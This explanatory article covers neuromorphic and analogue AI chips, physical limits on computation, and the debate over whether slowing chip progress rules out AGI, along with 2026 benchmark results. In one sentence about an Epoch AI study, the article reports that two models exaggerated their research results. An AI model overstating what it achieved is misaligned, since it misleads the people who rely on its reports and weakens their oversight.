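Loihi 2 used 126 times less energy than the graphics chip, counting only the energy above what the hardware uses when idle. Including idle energy, it used about half as much, but it took longer, mostly because of the time spent sending data to the board. The team estimates that ordinary processors on the board account for about 12.5 of its 16 watts of idle power. None of the figures include turning a recording into the description that the network uses.

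The difference would be smaller still in the team's intended use, a monitor that checks one sound per second and is idle nearly all the time. At the idle power implied by the table, the Loihi 2 board would use about 16 joules each second and the graphics chip about 26. The team projects that a board with a single Loihi 2 might idle at only 1.8 watts. But the network needs only about 300,000 multiplications per sound. A cheap microcontroller could do that on a small fraction of a watt, so it is a better comparison for this task than a graphics chip made for data centres.

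*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports a much larger advantage. Models of the roundworm's nervous system ran 514 to 1,211 times as fast on Loihi 2 as on a Jetson, Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices, and used about a thousandth of the energy or less. The advantage grew with model size. However, the Jetson ran NEURON, a general program for simulating neurons in detail, so the test compared two programs as well as two chips.

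Loihi 2 can also learn without help from another processor. In *All On-Board*, Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task from 1968, in which a program keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They divided the pole's possible angles and speeds into 72 combinations, and the chip learned how good a push in each direction would be for each combination. The chip also simulated the cart. Loihi 2 trained as many successful controllers as an ordinary processor in half the time, using about a hundredth of the power above idle. The team accepts that balancing a pole is not a hard test for modern AI, and chose it to show that the whole learning process could run on the chip.

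### A language model on Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model, which is closer to current AI. Most of the model's 370 million parameters are weights that are either zero or plus or minus a fixed amount, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. On 24 Loihi 2 chips, the model produced 41.5 word-pieces a second, using 405 millijoules for each. Two ordinary transformers of similar size, running on an Nvidia Jetson, each produced about 15 a second and used at least 719 and 785 millijoules per word-piece, respectively.

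On six tests of language and common sense, Abreu and colleagues' model scored 39.6 per cent on average, while a Qwen model with 500 million weights scored 51.1. Random guessing would score about 33. Abreu and colleagues had not yet put their model's first and last layers on the chips, and the last layer alone would need seven more chips.

Their results also show that a small prototype can mislead. They had estimated 59 millijoules per word-piece from measurements on a single chip, but the 24 chips used about seven times as much.

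On an H100, the same model generated only 13.4 word-pieces a second and used about 10 joules for each. The memory bottleneck can't explain this, because at 16 bits per weight the H100 can read the whole model from memory in about 0.22 milliseconds, fast enough for over 4,000 word-pieces a second. The software was probably a poor match for the chip. When reading a prompt of 16,000 word-pieces, the H100 used only 0.9 millijoules per word-piece, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2.

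Most of these tests gave the conventional chip one input at a time, which leaves much of it idle. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) found that a Jetson used up to 20 times less energy per input when it processed many together, though each answer took longer. In *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), the task was to remove noise from speech. Loihi 2 used 32 times less energy than a Jetson that handled one moment of sound at a time, but only about 3 times less than one that handled ten together. The Jetson also calculated with 32-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. Testing one input at a time is fair for a hearing aid, which can't wait for more sound to arrive, but not for a data centre with thousands of users.

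### Multiplying inside analogue memory

Some chips multiply by letting electricity flow through their memory. A memristor is a component whose resistance can be set with a voltage pulse and stays set without power. A grid of them can store a network's weights as conductances, which measure how easily current flows. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each memristor is its voltage multiplied by its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on their own.

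Suppose a column has two memristors, with conductances of 30 and 10 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The currents are 3 and 2 microamps, so 5 microamps flow out of the column. This is the weighted sum that a unit in a neural network computes. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million of these multiplications at once, without fetching weights from memory.

The difficulty is that digital circuits usually do the rest of the computing, so the chip has to convert numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers at the edges of the grid. Fischer and colleagues note that in some sensing systems, conversion and digital processing use most of the energy. Memristors also vary from one to the next, and Patel and colleagues describe the devices' unreliability as a continuing bottleneck.

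In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM tested an analogue chip with 35 million memory cells made of a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when disordered. They spread a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights over five such chips, and it was nearly as accurate as the original software. At best, the chip did 12.4 trillion operations per joule. An Nvidia B200 does about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at its peak speed and 1,000 watts. By these peak figures, the analogue chip is less than three times as efficient, and the team ran part of the network on other hardware.

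Attention, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others, is harder to do this way because its stored numbers change with every new word. In 2025 Nathan Leroux and colleagues proposed storing them in gain cells, which hold a number as an electric charge and are quick to rewrite. They estimated that attention could run up to about 100 times as fast as on graphics chips and use up to about 10,000 times less energy, in a model that performs about as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These figures come from simulated circuits, not a finished chip, and cover only attention. If attention uses a third of a model's energy, this approach could cut the model's total energy use by at most a third.

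### Keeping every weight on the chip

IBM's NorthPole is fully digital and doesn't use pulses. It has 256 processing cores with 192 megabytes of memory spread among them, and another 32 megabytes for incoming and outgoing data. Once the weights are in place, the chip never fetches them from outside. A large model has to run on many chips, each holding a few layers or part of one and passing only its results to the next.

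In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 8 billion weights on 84 NorthPole cards. Each of 28 users got a new word-piece every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 a second. With 4-bit weights, the model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original 16-bit version.

The cards and their six servers drew 10 kilowatts. More than half of that went to the servers and cooling, since each card typically uses less than 55 watts. The system produced about 10,300 word-pieces a second for all users, so each word-piece took nearly 1 joule. DeBole and colleagues did not measure a graphics chip for comparison, so the following is a rough calculation that assumes an H100 and its share of a server use 1,000 watts. To use less energy per word-piece than the NorthPole system, the H100 would have to produce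 more than about 37 word-pieces a second for each of the 28 users, or one for each user every 27 milliseconds. It can read 4 gigabytes of weights in 1.2 milliseconds, so this should be easy even though it must also read the users' records.

This is partly because NorthPole is made with an older process that produces larger transistors than the H100's. NorthPole's main strength is its quick response. An earlier system of 16 NorthPole cards ran a model with 3 billion weights at under a millisecond per word-piece.

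### Why frontier AI doesn't use them

Training is a large part of the explanation. Backpropagation relies on small changes in the weights having small effects, but a small change usually doesn't affect whether a spiking neuron fires, and occasionally makes it suddenly start or stop firing. Researchers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training. They usually train on conventional hardware and then copy the weights to the neuromorphic chip. NorthPole also depends on ordinary chips. Adapting the model with 8 billion weights took up to two weeks on eight H100s.

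Some neuromorphic chips can learn with local rules like Hebb's, which need little communication, but nobody has trained a competitive large language model with them. Shankar and colleagues list combining pulses with large pre-trained models as an open challenge.

When engineers train an analogue chip's network elsewhere, they use a digital model of the chip. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise or small manufacturing differences missing from the model can spoil the result. Engineers may therefore have to calibrate the model to each chip.

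Low precision reduces accuracy in digital chips too. When Abreu and colleagues prepared their language model for Loihi 2, using 16 bits for the signals between units did not lower its accuracy. With 8 bits, the average score fell to 35.4 per cent, close to what guessing would score.

The chips also have little memory. The robot controller in *The More the Merrier* (2026) has about 30,000 neurons, which would in theory fit on 4 of Loihi 2's processors. With its connections, the controller needs 250 to 300 processors, spread over two or three chips. A model of 120 billion weights fits on one H100 at 4 bits per weight but would need 440 NorthPole cards. NorthPole's memory also has to hold every user's text, so the 84-card system can serve 28 users with texts of 2,048 word-pieces, or 14 users with texts twice as long.

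Programmers have far better tools for graphics chips than for neuromorphic ones. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) attributes slow adoption partly to the variety of neuromorphic hardware and software, and says that common measures of performance don't account for communication. Intel released free software called Lava in 2021 to give the field shared tools.

Developers reply that the competition has not been fair. Fischer and colleagues say digital chips dominate mainly because they are easy to make and program and have mature tools, not because of any basic inability of the alternatives. AI researchers have also spent years choosing methods that suit graphics chips, and Abreu and colleagues argue for designing models and neuromorphic hardware together. DeBole and colleagues expect many companies to prefer small models, which need fewer NorthPole cards. Mike Davies,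 who leads Intel's neuromorphic research, has a more modest aim, saying that such chips are "never going to replace GPUs" for work that already runs well on them, according to ZDNET's *Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons*.

### Have they done anything that ordinary chips can't?

An ordinary computer could, given enough time, perform every task that these chips have performed. This is almost guaranteed for the digital chips, because an ordinary computer can calculate every pulse and sum. Their developers rely on this to check results. Abreu and colleagues, for example, compared Loihi 2's output with a simulation on conventional hardware. Analogue chips do the same arithmetic less exactly, and their noise is not known to let them compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot.

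Neuromorphic chips may still make some uses practical for the first time. A sensor that has to run for a year on a small battery might have enough power for a neuromorphic chip but not for a graphics chip. That would overcome a practical limit on power use rather than a limit in principle on machine intelligence.

### Could the layout make a machine conscious?

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives the layout of hardware a much larger role. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its measure of this, phi, is zero for a network in which signals only flow forwards, even if the network gives the same answers as one with loops. According to the theory, an ordinary computer that perfectly simulated a human brain would have hardly any consciousness,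 because its circuits don't influence one another as neurons do. A neuromorphic chip with physical feedback between its neurons might have more. The theory is controversial, and over a hundred researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling it pseudoscience. Even if it is right, the simulated brain would say and do everything the original would. The theory therefore conflicts with strong AI in Searle's sense, the claim that such a computer would have a mind, but it doesn't limit the tasks the computer could do.

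### When do developers expect wide use?

Intel said in 2021 that Lava would speed its progress towards commercial viability, but gave no date. In 2023, Jung and colleagues wrote that neuromorphic chips were not publicly available or part of widespread commercial devices. DeBole and colleagues said in 2025 that existing data centres could house NorthPole without special cooling, though it was still a research prototype.

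The clearest and most distant timetable comes from Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years, until between 2036 and 2041, building a new kind of chip (Peddie, 2026, *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*). His benchmark is the brain's power consumption of 20 watts, but he said only that the design might be neuromorphic, or modelled on the brain.

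## Will chips stop improving before machines can do all that people do?

Intel's new kind of chip may not be ready until 2041, so until then AI will have to run mostly on better versions of today's chips. In December 2025, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in "Why AGI Will Not Happen" that those chips have stopped improving in any way that matters, and that AGI will never arrive as a result. Dan Fu, who teaches at UC San Diego and is a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month in "Yes, AGI Can Happen".

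The dispute involves three claims: that chips are improving more slowly, that spending on them can't keep growing, and that strong AI is out of reach. The first two could be true even if the third is false.

### Dettmers's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper, but they do less to reduce the cost of moving data. Memory already takes up most of a chip, and more arithmetic units would sit idle because the memory couldn't supply them.
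2. Steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because later ideas mostly refine earlier ones.
3. AI developers used to get those resources cheaply, since each generation of chips did far more computing per dollar. That ended around 2018.
4. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each help only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Hardly any are left.
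5. The cost of progress therefore now grows exponentially. Developers have "maybe one, maybe two more years" in which they can improve models by using more computing power, and that won't get them to AGI.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a model gains 10 points on a test whenever its training computation grows tenfold. Gaining 40 points then takes 10,000 times as much computation. If chips come to deliver 10,000 times as much computation per dollar, the bill stays the same, but if they don't improve, it is 10,000 times as high. Similarly, Markov writes in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* that packing more transistors onto a chip "now requires ever-increasing efforts".

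Dettmers uses AGI to mean a machine that can do everything people do, including physical work. A computer that could do every intellectual task but couldn't fold laundry would be strong AI but not AGI in this sense. He expects robots to learn slowly because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. He adds that factories already have specialised machines, and that many of the remaining jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. But that last argument is about whether automation is worth the money, and machines might still be able to do those jobs.

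### Fu's reply

Fu answers that developers use only a small part of the computing power they already have. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, reports that recent training runs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used about 20 per cent of their chips' peak computing power. The figure is often below 10 per cent when people use a finished model.

Meta reported that each chip did 390 trillion operations a second while training its largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit numbers. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov calculates that this is 20 per cent of an H100's peak speed for such numbers. The peak for 16-bit numbers is half as high, so the same speed would have been about 40 per cent of it. Part of the unused capacity therefore exists only because Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic, which doubled the peak without doubling the speed of the memory.

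Better use of existing chips is another improvement that developers can make only once. Even perfect software could raise the share of a chip's capacity in use only from 20 per cent to 100, a fivefold gain. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, so this gain would equal about one year of growth. The potential gain looks larger for running models, but many arithmetic units are idle during that work because they are waiting for memory, as Dettmers would expect.

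Fu's other argument is stronger. Developers had trained the models available in December 2025 on older chips and had barely begun to use clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones. Models should therefore have kept improving in 2026 even if chip design had stopped immediately.

The two men discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* and agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Both also thought agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were useful. Fu said that agents could already help with some of the hardest programming he knows, the low-level code that runs on graphics chips. Dettmers wrote that month that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of all code and text. He had dictated his essay against AGI and let an AI model write over 95 per cent of the final wording.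 But he also spent more than 100 hours building an agent system to handle his email, then timed himself and found that ordinary Gmail was faster.

### The least energy a computation needs

Physics does set a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing takes. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing a bit of information must release some heat. To see why, picture a bit as a single gas molecule in a box, where the left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means making sure that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. You can do this by slowly pushing in a piston from the right until the molecule has only half the space. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing it takes work, which leaves the box as heat. At a constant temperature, the work is

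E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. The factor ln 2, about 0.693, comes from halving the space. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. An operation erases many bits, but even if it erased 1,000, the chip would use 250,000 times the minimum energy.

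Ordinary chips can't get close to the minimum, because transistors have to switch reliably and signals have to travel along wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how far the usual kind of silicon chip could still improve. They added up the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²).

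Here C is the capacitance of a wire per metre, L is the average wire length, N is the number of wires that an operation charges, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. They concluded that chips could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient as the H100, with even odds of becoming at least about 200 times as efficient.

With a middle value from each range, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per 4-bit operation. So Dettmers is right that moving data would still take a lot of energy, even within the arithmetic circuits of a nearly ideal chip. The wires in this estimate average at most 190 nanometres, whereas data from main memory travels millimetres or centimetres. Because the estimate leaves out these longer movements, which use the most energy, a complete AI system might improve by less than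 200 times.

Other kinds of chip could go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates a possible gain of about a millionfold for technology that approaches Landauer's limit. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do even better.

None of these limits rules out strong AI. If a brain can do everything a person does on 20 watts, physics permits human intelligence at that power. Dettmers argues that human brains have reached a physical limit of their own, because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to feed larger brains for both herself and her baby. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gets about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, which is about 36 times as many as an H100 but only a sixth of what Ho and colleagues expect from the best silicon.

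### How large can a training run get?

Training a larger model in the same time requires more chips, which then have to exchange more data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates two limits for a three-month training run. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, chips like the H100 would spend more and more of their time moving data instead of calculating. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the run couldn't finish in three months with any number of chips.

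The second limit comes from latency, the minimum time one chip needs to get a message to another. During training, a model reads a batch of text, adjusts its weights, and only then starts the next batch. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a model has 120 layers, and the chips that share a layer have to exchange results after each of its two matrix multiplications. Each batch passes through the model once forwards and once backwards, which makes 480 exchanges.
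2. Each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds, so a batch takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
3. Three months is therefore long enough for about 1.8 billion batches. With 4 million word-pieces in each, the model can read about 7 × 10¹⁵ word-pieces.
4. A common rule is to train on 20 word-pieces for every weight. The largest possible model then has nearly 400 trillion weights.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every word-piece, which comes to roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

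Faster chips would hardly help, because the time is spent waiting for messages. Two facts support Dettmers. Latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of this hardware, and the H100 reaches the first limit sooner than the older A100 because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and connections did.

However, the limits depend on how developers train their models. If they can use larger batches without making learning less efficient, training requires fewer rounds of messages. Epoch AI calculates that if one published finding about batch sizes holds, the first limit would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

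The largest known training run so far, for xAI's July 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The first limit is 40 times as high, and runs would reach it in late 2027 if they grew fivefold each year. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, that many chips could already do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, a quarter of the first limit.

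A shortage of electricity might not stop developers before then either. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that by 2030 a single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, which companies were already discussing, could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Have chips improved since 2018?

Epoch AI has measured how much computing power AI companies get per dollar. It multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. This removes the effect of two of Dettmers's one-off features, the moves to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. By this measure, performance per dollar still grew by about 49 per cent a year, after inflation, between early 2023 and the end of 2025.

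| Chip | First appears in the sales data | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | Early 2023 | 0.63 |
| Nvidia H100 | Early 2023 | 0.80 |
| Google TPU v6e | Mid-2024 | 5.68 |
| Nvidia GB200 | Late 2024 | 1.72 |
| Nvidia GB300 | Mid-2025 | 2.30 |

Google's figure looks so high partly because the company makes the chips for its own use, so the price doesn't include a profit margin like Nvidia's.

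Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as companies switched to the newest Nvidia chips. Someone who looked only at the first period could easily have concluded that progress had ended.

These figures start too late to test the claim about 2018, but the V100, Nvidia's leading AI chip that year, allows a rough comparison. By the same measure, a V100 at its 2020 price of just under $9,000 delivers about 2.2 × 10¹¹ bit-operations a second per dollar. The GB300 delivers about 1.4 × 10¹², more than six times as many, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. The V100 already had fast stacked memory and special circuits for matrices, so those features can't explain the increase, and on this evidence Dettmers's date is wrong.

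His concern about memory is better supported. The V100 reads 900 gigabytes a second, or about 100 megabytes a second per dollar of its price. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and cost about $26,000 in 2025, or about 130 megabytes a second per dollar. Without adjusting for inflation, arithmetic per dollar grew about 2.7 times from the V100 to the H100, while memory speed per dollar rose by less than a third. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also lists stacked memory and the packaging that joins it to processors as the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025.

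Newer hardware seems better balanced. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year before November 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Chips appear set to keep improving in the next generation. Nvidia's Rubin does 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, more than three times as many as its predecessor, according to SemiAnalysis. Both chips use 4-bit numbers, so the gain doesn't come from using fewer bits. Performance per dollar will grow by less if Rubin costs more than its predecessor.

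### Can spending keep growing?

Most of the growth in training computation comes from spending more, and only a small part from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from better chips gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in computation. Dettmers is right that this growth in spending can't go on for long. At that rate, if training a leading model cost $1 billion in 2026, it would cost $150 billion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2032.

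Chip improvement had not reached its limit by the end of 2026. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI.

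However, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than their businesses bring in. If the four companies kept raising their spending by 80 per cent a year, it would reach nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the United States now produces in a year. AI would have to earn enormous revenues to pay for that.

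If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving by 49 per cent a year, training computation would grow much more slowly, but it would still increase tenfold in about six years. It has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Another increase of that size would take 23 years with better chips alone, compared with less than six at the recent rate.

Developers can also do more with the same computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Better chips account for only a small part of this fall, so most of it must come from better models and software, and perhaps from smaller profit margins.

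The effect is clearest on a single machine. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows open models on Apple laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory. On an index that combines several tests, one new model raised the score from 14 to 33. In April 2026, a model with 27 billion weights scored 46 and took up only 15 gigabytes.

### What machines did in 2026

Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If improvement was about to stop when Dettmers wrote, the following year should have shown some sign of it. Dettmers's second step implies a straight line that takes exponentially more computation, but he also expected the line to flatten soon.

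Models made large gains on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the best model in early 2025 got 8 per cent right. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent, though it could use tools. The writer Benjamin Todd had predicted that models would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that they had reached 94 per cent by September.

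Results in AI research were more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. Fu wants to improve that kind of software, so agents may not yet help much with using chips more fully.

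Coming up with new research ideas is harder to assess. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate agent ran them. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two slightly older models to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, which the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent, and both exaggerated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked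 on the questions rejected both results.

These failures are the best evidence from 2026 for Dettmers's view, since research is an intellectual task that strong AI would have to do. But they don't show that a shortage of computing power caused them. The models ran the experiments but didn't find the right idea, and better training might fix that without better chips.

Robots also did worse than chatbots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Models made for robots can do much better on a narrow job. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. It still failed once in every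 25 attempts, which would be far too often for most factories. Dettmers's prediction about physical work therefore looks more likely to hold than his prediction about scaling, though a year is a short time to judge either.

### From a slowdown to "never"

Dettmers concludes from slower growth that AGI will never happen, but his essay doesn't estimate how much more computation AGI requires or show that nobody could ever supply it, and the conclusion depends on both. If AGI needs 10 times the computation of today's largest training runs, better chips could supply it in about six years at the recent rate of improvement, with no increase in spending. If it needs 1,000 times as much, they would take about 17 years, and silicon might reach its efficiency limit first. If it needs ten billion times as much, silicon chips will probably never be enough.

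His claim is therefore about a limit of cost, and its strength depends on how much computing power it takes to match a brain, which nobody knows. In 2015 he estimated 10²¹ FLOP/s. Colossus 2 has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
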